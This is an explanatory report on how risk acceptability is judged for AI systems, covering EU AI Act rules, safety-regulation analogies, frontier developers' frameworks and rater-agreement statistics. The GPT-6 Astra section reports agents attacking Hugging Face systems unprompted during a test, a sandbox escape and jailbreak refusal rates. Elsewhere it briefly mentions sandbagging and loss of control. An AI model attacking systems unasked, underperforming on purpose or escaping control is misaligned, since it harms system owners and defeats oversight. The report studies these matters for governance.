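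Comparing the tool with the recruiters it replaces avoids that mistake. If recruiters reading all 18,000 CVs would wrongly reject 45% of the qualified applicants, or 2,880 people, the tool and its review already do better. If the recruiters' rate were 30%, or 1,920 people, the current tool would fail and the retrained one would pass. Few employers will know their recruiters' rate, so someone would have to measure it. A tool could also pass if it were only slightly better than careless recruiters, or if it made fewer mistakes overall but more mistakes about disabled applicants.

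The draft standard defines the state of the art as what people in the field currently and generally accept as good practice, which need not include the latest research. Whether the CV tool's remaining risk is acceptable therefore depends on what competing tools do. If the whole industry penalises career breaks, the company may do so too.

Limits work differently because they concern the kind of harm rather than the amount. EU law does not let an employer reject a woman for being pregnant, even to save money. If the tool lowered the scores of three applicants whose CVs mentioned a pregnancy, the company would have to correct that, however well the tool performed otherwise. In *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI*, Smuha and colleagues (2021) wanted close scrutiny of a much wider range of harms. They criticised the Commission's proposal for not requiring every interference with a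 fundamental right to pass tests of necessity and proportionality. Forbidding certain reasons for rejection still does not settle whether the many rejections caused by ordinary error are acceptable.

For the CV tool, the best combination is probably a limit on rejections for forbidden reasons, a duty to make the remaining errors as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and a check that the result is no worse than human recruitment. With the check alone, the company could avoid retraining the tool, even though retraining is cheap and would help hundreds of people.

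### How other safety fields decide

EU medical device law requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of an electrosurgical unit, which uses electric current in operations. Lowering its power would reduce the risk, but the manufacturer doesn't have to lower it so far that the unit stops being effective. The overall benefits must still outweigh the remaining risks.

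The role of cost has been more contentious. ISO 14971 once treated "as far as possible" as similar to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which let manufacturers consider cost. The Commission objected in 2010, and the 2012 European edition ruled out economic considerations. The trade group for notified bodies then reported uncertainty about when manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to keep the economic analysis in a separate document. Assessors came to accept state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a manufacturer had done enough.

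A trade group's paper and some consultants' advice suggest that a strict rule can lead manufacturers to leave cost out of their records while still considering it in the decision, which makes the decision harder to check. These sources don't show how most manufacturers behaved.

Medical devices are also an imperfect model for hiring tools. A patient usually receives both the benefit and the risk of a device, whereas with the CV tool the employer saves time and the applicants bear the risk. A notified body also reviews the manufacturer's judgement for all but the lowest-risk devices.

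British safety regulation relies on the principle that risk should be reduced "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which courts have interpreted since *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949. As a guideline, the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those figures, the organisation must show that it has met the ALARP standard. Aviation regulators are more exact in their guidance for large airliners, which is that a catastrophic system failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

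In both fields, a public body sets the limit and the company shows that it meets it. The regulators could set numerical limits because they were counting deaths and had long accident records. Nobody has comparable records of unfair rejections by software, although audits could begin to supply them. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers of the most advanced AI models mostly set their own thresholds, based on what a model can do.

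### The case for reasonableness

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act took the requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible" from medical device law but left out the definition that protects a device's benefits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued in 2023 that this was unworkable because a developer can always add one more safeguard. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which required risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable".

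Their idea of reasonableness comes from negligence law. Courts in common law countries consider how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, what precautions would cost, and how much those precautions would reduce the activity's usefulness. Fraser and Bello y Villarino illustrate the last factor with a speed limit of five kilometres an hour, which would prevent many deaths but remove most of the reason for having cars. By the same reasoning, a system with few benefits may be unacceptable even after its maker has done everything possible to reduce its risks.

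They give risk more weight than cost. They argue that the provider should choose caution where the facts are uncertain, and they suggest ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a compromise because it lets a provider skip a measure only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. In some versions, the acceptable disproportion grows with the risk, so a provider would have to spend relatively more to prevent a possible death than to prevent a minor loss.

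They discuss the objection that reasonable people weigh these factors differently and that a company will prefer the weights that save it money. Even judges, who have a constitutional role that software engineers lack, find the weighing difficult. The Commission itself wrote in 2000 that judging acceptable risk for society is "an eminently political responsibility".

Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore pair reasonableness with what they call civic legitimacy. Affected groups should have a say in what counts as acceptable, and regulators should make these judgements or at least guide them. For hiring tools, an authority might publish a maximum error rate after hearing from applicants, disability organisations and employers, but the company would still choose how to meet it.

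The final Act reflects only part of this advice. It includes Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible" for risk reduction through design, but not the word "reasonably" or the involvement of outside experts and stakeholders. Legal scholars disagree about whether a provider may now consider costs and benefits. Article 9 requires "appropriate" measures and an "appropriate balance" in implementing them, which leaves some room for considering cost. The argument that a system's benefits can justify a higher risk is weaker, because Article 9 does not mention benefits.

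A later article, *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm Under the EU AI Act*, reads the Act's final text as a form of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). On this view, the Act's bans cover intolerable risks, and providers of high-risk systems must reduce risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. If a system's risk is still unacceptable after state-of-the-art measures, the provider should not release it. The acceptable level of risk also falls over time, since a bias that nobody can remove today becomes unacceptable once there is a reliable way to remove it.

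This reading is practical, and it would require the CV company to retrain its tool. But the Act doesn't mention gross disproportion, and the Commission has rejected ALARP for medical devices. Until a court or official guidance settles the point, a provider that relies on ALARP should record its costs and reasoning, so that an authority can see what the provider declined to do.

### Limited, justified and open to change

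*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to fairness between people. It argues that robots that keep learning after release, and whose behaviour designers can't fully predict, will sometimes act against human values whatever designers do. It also argues that this doesn't make the resulting risk acceptable, and sets three conditions for accepting it.

The risk must be limited. Besides likelihood and severity, the assessor considers how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, how long the effects last, whether anyone can reverse them, and whether small risks could add up. The decision to tolerate the risk must also be publicly justified, and the justification depends on who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it, and who can obtain protection or redress. The judgement must also be open to change. Van Lier and colleagues compare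 this with playground equipment, which can be judged safe until hotter summers make it hot enough to burn children.

The second condition rests on the philosopher Taebi's distinction between acceptance and acceptability. People may accept a technology because they lack information or alternatives, so their use of it doesn't show that its risks are ethically acceptable. Applicants who submit CVs to an employer that uses the tool have hardly accepted its risks, since many don't know about the tool and refusing it would mean giving up the chance of a job. Cutting wrongful rejections from 2,304 to 728 wouldn't meet this condition if the remaining 728 people had no way to challenge the result. A simple appeal procedure might do more to meet it than a further gain in accuracy.

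The framework is better at finding unfairness than at settling disputes. It requires developers to reduce risk "as far as reasonably possible", which again raises the question of what is reasonable, and it gives no procedure for deciding whether a public justification has succeeded. Van Lier and colleagues point out that it is hard to say who may legitimately choose a robot's values when not everyone can take part, and the same difficulty applies to choosing who may accept its risks.

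### Should providers set their own criteria?

Providers know their systems best. The CV company knows which errors its tool makes, which it can correct and how a correction would affect the rest of the system. High-risk AI is also too varied for a single acceptable level of risk. A 10% error rate might be good for a first reading of CVs and terrible for software that detects cancer, and a standard written for all providers can't list a level for every use. A fixed level could also become outdated within months, or encourage companies to stop improving once they reach it.

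The company, however, benefits from a lenient criterion for acceptable risk. A stricter criterion means more testing and a later release, while most of the harm from a looser one falls on applicants who will never be its customers. The company can also choose a convenient method of calculating the risk, which Gasiola and colleagues call risk hacking. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's announcement in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept as it competed with OpenAI. They concede that Google's earlier level may have been too cautious, but they object to Google changing it for commercial reasons.

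Leaving the decision to standards bodies would only partly solve this. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, asked experts about the EU's committee on AI standards, and most said civil society groups face prohibitive barriers, including the time required and the dominance of industry voices. Outside assessors also have little experience to draw on. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites an analysis in which the Commission's research centre found no other EU product standards of this type that have to integrate fundamental rights.

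*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a stricter separation of roles. Its statistical method certifies AI against a maximum failure rate, which someone other than the developer must set after public deliberation. Tests can estimate how often the CV tool fails, but they can't determine what failure rate society should tolerate. The certification record would include that maximum and the reasons for it, so that regulators could audit them and affected people could contest them.

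Providers know how their tools work, which is a reason to let them choose their safeguards and propose criteria, but that knowledge doesn't show how much harm applicants should have to bear, so it doesn't justify giving providers the final say. It would be sensible for regulators to set outer limits for each type of use, starting with common ones such as hiring, and let providers set stricter criteria within them. Until regulators do so, providers could at least publish their criteria, so that applicants can see a limit such as 40% and object to it.

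### When a deployer inherits the risk

The employer that buys the CV tool also takes on a risk that the provider judged acceptable. The 2021 proposal would have required providers to tell users about the residual risks they had accepted. The final text instead requires instructions that cover the tool's accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could lead to harm. It doesn't expressly require providers to disclose how they decided which risks were acceptable.

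The employer should ask for the criteria, and for the error rates for different groups of applicants, before it signs a contract. It can make the purchase conditional on the answers and require the company selling the tool to report any change in the criteria. A large employer can insist on this, but a small one may have to accept the tool as it is or go without.

After buying the tool, the employer can apply a stricter criterion of its own. It might review 40% of rejections instead of 20%, use the tool only for office jobs, or stop using it if an audit finds that more than 30% of qualified applicants are still rejected. If the employer has to suspend use under Article 26 because the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must also inform the company and the market surveillance authority. If the employer substantially modifies the tool, which is a high-risk system, it becomes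 the provider under the Act and has to make the Article 9(5) judgement itself.

Data protection law offers one way to get an outside opinion in advance. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the employer must consult the data protection authority before it processes any applications if its data protection impact assessment shows a high risk that it can't reduce. The authority normally has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and it can prohibit the processing.

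## How does the assessment change for general-purpose models?

Suppose the CV company rebuilds its tool on another developer's large language model. The company still has to assess the tool under the EU AI Act, but the model's developer may not know that the tool exists. Other customers could be using the same model to write software, summarise court judgments or answer teenagers' questions about their health. The Act calls a model with such varied uses a general-purpose AI model and gives its developer separate duties. The heaviest duties apply only to the most advanced models.

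### Assessing a model without a single purpose

A general-purpose model accepts almost any instruction, so its developer can't start from one intended purpose or come close to listing every use and misuse. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

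The worst harms also have few precedents, so their probability is hard to estimate. The CV tool's auditors could count wrongful rejections in a sample of 1,800 applications, but no such sample exists for epidemics that AI helped someone cause. The absence of any so far is consistent with a negligible risk, but also with a serious risk that has existed for only a year or two.

The developer may never see how the model is finally used. If it offers the model over the internet, it can monitor requests, but it may not know what a customer's software does with the answers. If it lets people download the model, it can't monitor their use or take the model back.

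Most risk management standards for AI predate general-purpose models and deal with narrower systems. *Open Problems*, published in April 2026, goes through each stage of risk management and sorts the unsolved problems into three kinds: those on which scientists disagree, those where AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, and those where companies fail to do what everyone agrees they should. It proposes no solutions, but the distinction is useful because more research would help with the first kind but not the last, which calls for enforcement.

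### The EU code of practice

Independent experts drafted the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The chairs who led the drafting assumed the chapter would affect 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

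The chapter largely reverses the order of the CV company's assessment. The developer starts from severe outcomes and asks whether its model could help to bring them about. It must always consider four:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
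- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The developer must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. The code gives discrimination as an example, but a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale. Models that are much older can also rank CVs unfairly, so a developer could reasonably leave that risk to the CV company.

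For each systemic risk, the developer writes scenarios. One might describe a criminal group with no specialist programmers that uses the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software, write a program that exploits it, and lock the hospital's records until someone pays. Assessors can break the crime into steps and ask what the model adds at each one, compared with tools the group already has. The code requires "appropriate" scenarios without specifying how many or how detailed.

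The developer then collects evidence from sources such as past incidents and expert interviews, and from testing the model. The testers must draw out the model's full abilities with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Under the code, 20 working days is enough for most of these evaluations. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

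The code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate may be a probability distribution, a cell in a risk matrix or a single word such as "moderate". A developer can therefore meet this requirement without giving a number. If it uses a risk matrix, the matrix will have the same faults as the CV company's.

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer sets risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The developer also adds a safety margin in case its tests missed an ability, the model improves after testing or someone bypasses the safeguards. The developer may proceed only if it judges every systemic risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. As with the CV tool, the company that wants to sell the product makes that judgement, but here it must send its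 reasons to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the time of release.

### Responsibility inside the company

A developer's head of research has an interest in concluding that a model is ready. The code therefore asks companies to assign responsibility for managing the risk, supporting and monitoring that work, overseeing it from the board or a similar body, and checking independently that it is adequate. A company can satisfy this measure by, among other things, giving the monitoring role to a senior executive who doesn't also run research or product development, though small companies have simpler options.

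The Code's allocation of risk responsibility was unclear enough for the European Commission's technology department to publish a separate study on 28 October 2026. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist. Separate roles make it harder to ignore a warning, but everyone in these roles except an outside auditor still works for, or sits on the board of, a company that profits from releasing the model.

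### Duties in force and companies that have signed

The legal duties behind the code have applied since August 2025, although providers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk.

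In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list. Companies that haven't signed have the same legal duties and must show compliance another way. Signing gives less protection than following a harmonised standard would, because the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) does not treat adherence as "conclusive evidence of compliance".

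### The developers' own frameworks

Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind in September 2023. It defined capability levels and the safeguards a model at each level would need. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and legislators in the EU, California and New York drew on them.

Anthropic has changed its approach since then. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, gives prominence to Risk Reports, a safety roadmap and recommendations for the whole industry, and puts notes on the old safety levels in an appendix. GovAI, a research organisation, thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but added that the benefit would depend on how Anthropic carried out the change and how competitors reacted. According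 to Anthropic's log of policy changes, since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body intended to represent the public interest, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, still relies on thresholds, which mark the abilities at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. In the April update the company added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some fields. The company applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. An analysis of the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new levels but called the governance section thin and objected to the reliance on "internal judgment with limited external accountability".

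OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own thresholds, High and Critical. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in the EU and California, and uses three tiers for most risks. When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it may treat the model as having reached it. It also regards the results of a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because users may later find better ways to prompt it or connect it to better tools.

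OpenAI's governance framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI considers its approach to that risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That is a reasonable view of influence campaigns, which depend on how many people use a model and for what. But manipulation is one of the code's four compulsory risks, which all require measurable tiers based on capabilities, so OpenAI's public framework appears to fall short of the code.

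### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra is an example of a framework in practice. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model, which was still in development. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

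OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protected area and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

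The Critical rating required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI prepared for the risks that criminals could use Astra and that Astra could attack something without being asked. An unprompted attack had happened before, when OpenAI's agents compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a test of hacking skills. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's, to isolate and monitor its training systems better.

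| Safeguard test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused hacking requests designed to get past its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack nearby security systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% | 0% |

These are large improvements, but neither percentage measures the remaining risk. If each disguised request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses software to detect abuse, monitors accounts and restricts who can use the most advanced hacking abilities. Even if a model does nothing wrong in 300 tests, its true rate of wrongdoing could be as high as about 1%.

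Two days before releasing Astra on 3 September, OpenAI stated in a document on the remaining risk that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The document gives no probability of a severe attack, no range, and no level of risk that OpenAI would have considered too high. It is more specific about the effect on customers, whose legitimate work the safeguards may slow or stop.

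OpenAI continued to assess Astra after its release. OpenAI (2026) noted on 22 September, in the change log of Astra's system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, that it had updated some alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works all day with its user's accounts has more opportunities to cause harm than a chatbot that answers one question. The code requires a developer to update its report to the AI Office when a model's use or its access to tools changes materially.

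Astra also appears to have reached the top cyber tier in OpenAI's governance framework, because that tier has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold. The code requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, so OpenAI would need to define a fourth tier.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law treats a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also send the state's emergency office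 regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with an agreed start date of 1 January 2027. The act similarly requires large developers to publish their safety measures, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

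The deadlines for reporting incidents differ. New York allows 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

Neither state sets an acceptable level of risk. A developer that followed a lax published framework would be in a stronger legal position than one that broke a strict one. This gives companies a reason to promise little, although publication lets outsiders compare their promises.

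### From capability to likelihood

All these frameworks depend heavily on tests of what a model can do, whereas risk also depends on who uses it, how often they try to cause harm and what stands in their way. A simplified model of criminal hacking makes the difference clear:

expected damage = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × added chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, criminals make 200 serious attempts a year to use a model, and 10% get past its safeguards. For those who do, the model raises the chance of a successful attack by 20 percentage points, and each successful attack costs €5 million. The expected damage is 200 × 0.10 × 0.20 × €5 million = €20 million a year. Attacks by friendly testers help to estimate how often the safeguards fail, and capability tests help to estimate how much the model raises the chance of success. Neither measures the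 number of attempts. If that number could be anywhere from 20 to 2,000, a model with the same test scores could cause expected damage of anywhere from €2 million to €200 million a year.

With capability thresholds, a developer can measure a model's abilities before release, when nobody can yet count attempts at misuse, and prepare safeguards in time. This is sensible when a single successful attempt could be catastrophic. But a threshold doesn't show whether the safeguards are strong enough, and focusing on it can divert attention from weaker abilities that cause more harm because millions of people use them.

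A few researchers have tried to estimate the missing probabilities. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if a language model could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell to 0.4% if governments and developers also adopted safeguards such as mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

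The extra 1.2 percentage points amount to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year (0.012 × 100,000), and the safeguards would prevent about nine-tenths of them. A government could compare that reduction with the cost of screening, which it couldn't do if the risk were only rated "critical". However, the figures are expert opinions about an event with almost no track record. Most of the experts also seem to have misjudged current models, since they expected that level of skill only after 2030 and tests indicated that one model already had it.

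*Open Problems* reports that others have adapted risk analysis methods from nuclear power and aviation. Those industries can base their calculations on long records of component failures. AI developers often have to use expert judgement instead, so their results may look more exact than they are. Even so, writing down an uncertain estimate of the number of attempts is better than leaving it out, because other people can then challenge it.

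### Outside audits

OpenAI chose Astra's thresholds, ran many of the tests and judged the results. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders should verify such work with secure access to confidential information, as financial auditors do. They say publishing more would not be enough, because some details must stay secret and others need an expert to interpret them. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The Hugging Face incident supports this broad scope, since it happened during a test and not while a customer was using the model.

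Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and still relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. They recommend this level for advanced AI generally. The second gives the auditor more access and requires less trust in the company, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The fourth would allow an auditor to rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

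There are serious objections to audits with deep access. Such access creates another way for secrets, or the model itself, to leak. Few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked, or hope to work, for the companies they would audit. An auditor paid by the company has a reason to please it. Findings can go out of date within days or weeks as the model changes, while customers still take reassurance from the certificate. Brundage and colleagues recognise most of these problems, and propose waiting periods between jobs, other ways of paying auditors, continuous monitoring and a public body to supervise the auditors. New York City's experience with hiring tools suggests that public supervision matters most, because compulsory audits achieved little there while nobody checked them properly.

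Regulators currently have to rely mainly on what companies tell them. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches in such cases (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In an open letter, also described by Uuk, three civil society groups objected that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

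The objections are good reasons to limit and protect auditors' access, but they don't justify leaving companies to check themselves. An auditor could rerun the test behind Astra's 91.5% refusal rate, look for unfavourable results that OpenAI left out, and find out whether anyone at the company had argued against the release. But it couldn't predict any better than OpenAI how many criminals will try to misuse the model.

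## Do different assessors reach the same answer?

Two careful assessors can follow the same procedure for the CV tool and still disagree about the remaining risk. One may rate a wrongful rejection as minor because the applicant can apply elsewhere, while the other may rate it as serious because the applicant could be out of work for months. If the company would release the tool on one assessor's advice and withdraw it on the other's, applicants' protection depends on which assessor the company hires.

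### Reliability and validity

Risk ratings are reliable if different assessors give the same rating to the same case, and valid if the ratings match the harm that occurs. Assessors can agree and still be wrong. For example, if two assessors both forget that recruiters re-read only a fifth of the rejected CVs, their estimates of wrongful rejections may match, but both will be far too low.

Disagreement between assessors is stronger evidence about validity than agreement is, because if two assessors give very different probabilities for the same harm, at least one of them must be wrong. Reliability is also much easier to test than validity, because the company needs only a second assessor and doesn't have to wait for the outcome. Assessors may agree on every rating while overlooking the same hazard, and *Evaluation of the quality of safety and risk analysis* proposes coverage as a separate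 measure.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of reliability is the percentage of cases to which two assessors give the same rating. It can be misleading, because assessors who call nearly everything acceptable will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two assessors judge 100 risks, and each calls 80 of them acceptable:

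| | Assessor B: acceptable | Assessor B: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A: acceptable | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Assessor A: unacceptable | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two assessors agreed on 80 of the 100 risks. If each had called 80 risks acceptable and 20 unacceptable at random, they would have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. This low figure reflects a real problem, since they agreed on only 10 of the 30 risks that at least one of them considered unacceptable. If each had called 50 risks acceptable, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

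Careful assessors can get a low reliability coefficient even when most of their scores match. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), researchers scored the risk level of 57 answers to rheumatology cases twice under identical settings. The two scores matched 88% of the time, but kappa was only 0.16. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports a similar result and explains that when most cases receive the same score, the scores vary too little for this kind of coefficient to show much agreement. Reliability reports should therefore give the percentage agreement, the coefficient and the spread of the ratings.

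Scales with several levels need other statistics. A weighted kappa gives partial credit when raters choose nearby levels. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between cases rather than from differences between raters or random error. By one common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance and works with any number of raters.

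### Experiments with human raters

Some of the poorest agreement between assessors is in mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and anxiety. They spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising on examples. The psychiatrists then worked separately, without knowing which of four language models had written each response.

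They rated every response on eight five-point scales. The ICC for a single psychiatrist was 0.16 for the likelihood of harm and 0.19 for its severity, so less than a fifth of the variation reflected differences between the responses. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised these figures to only 0.37 and 0.41. The standard formula for the reliability of an average is:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

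r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters. By this formula, a company would need about 16 psychiatrists to reach a reliability of 0.75 for likelihood, and few companies would pay for that many.

The psychiatrists also barely distinguished likelihood from severity. Their ratings on the two scales correlated at 0.91, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. An assessor who multiplied such ratings to estimate risk would be counting nearly the same judgement twice.

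Raters sometimes agree more closely about chatbot conversations. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters judged how chatbots replied over many days to someone with worsening delusions. Their agreement (ICC) was 0.82 on the stage a chatbot had reached in recognising the problem, but only 0.37 on its emotional support.

Raters agreed much more often in a study of computer security. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) studied threats to a Google protocol that lets AI agents make payments. One person rated the threats, and eight others from universities and industry then rated a selection of 25. Each of the eight rated 15 threats after two practice examples.

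These raters answered 21 set questions about each threat, such as whether an attacker would need the victim to do something, instead of choosing a severity level themselves. A formula converted their answers into a score from 0 to 10 and a severity band. Pairs of raters arrived at the same band 92% of the time, and 111 of the 120 ratings matched the original band. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80, but with only 25 threats its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98.

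The wide bands make agreement easier. "Medium" runs from 4.0 to 6.9, so two raters could answer several questions differently and still reach the same band. The 92% figure therefore shows that the method gives a repeatable band, which a manager would act on, but not that the raters judged each threat the same way.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), two assessors scored 15 security controls in each of two open-source AI projects from 0 to 3, using only a fixed list of files as evidence. They gave the same score in 18 of the 30 cases (60%) and differed by at most one point in 29 (97%).

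If the assessors had given out the same scores in random order, they would still have been within one level about 68% of the time, so the 97% is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Kappa was 0.41 with no credit for near misses, 0.58 with some credit and 0.73 with the most generous weighting. A researcher could therefore call agreement on the same 30 pairs of scores moderate or substantial, depending on the weighting.

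| Study | Raters and cases | Rating | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists, 360 responses | Likelihood of harm, 1–5 | ICC 0.16 |
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists, 360 responses | Severity of harm, 1–5 | ICC 0.19 |
| *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* | 4 raters, 449 daily sets of replies | Recognition of the problem | ICC 0.82 |
| *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* | 4 raters, 449 daily sets of replies | Emotional support | ICC 0.37 |
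| Aviv and colleagues | 8 raters, 25 threats | Severity band, from set questions | 92% exact, alpha 0.80 |
| Huang and colleagues | 2 assessors, 30 scores | Strength of a control, 0–3 | 60% exact, kappa 0.41–0.73 |

### Why the results differ

The coefficients in the table are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used different statistics and scales. But the gap between the psychiatrists and the payment raters is too large for statistics alone to explain. The most likely explanation is that the psychiatrists had more to decide. A psychiatrist rating the likelihood of harm has to imagine who will read the response, what that person will do next and how bad the result would be. A security rater deciding whether an attack needs the victim's help can usually find the answer in a description of the attack.

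The disagreements in Huang and colleagues' study fit this explanation. They arose mostly where a project's documents described a practice but no file proved that anyone enforced it. For one project, one assessor scored vulnerability scanning 0 and the other scored it 2. The rubric didn't specify whether a written intention counts, so each assessor had to decide.

A formula can also hide a judgement made by its designers. The payment raters' score gives equal weight to ordinary security severity and to the extra danger from AI agents. The designers chose that weighting, so none of the eight raters had to agree with it. If the CV company wrote a formula that scored every wrongful rejection as "minor", its assessors would agree almost perfectly without making applicants any safer.

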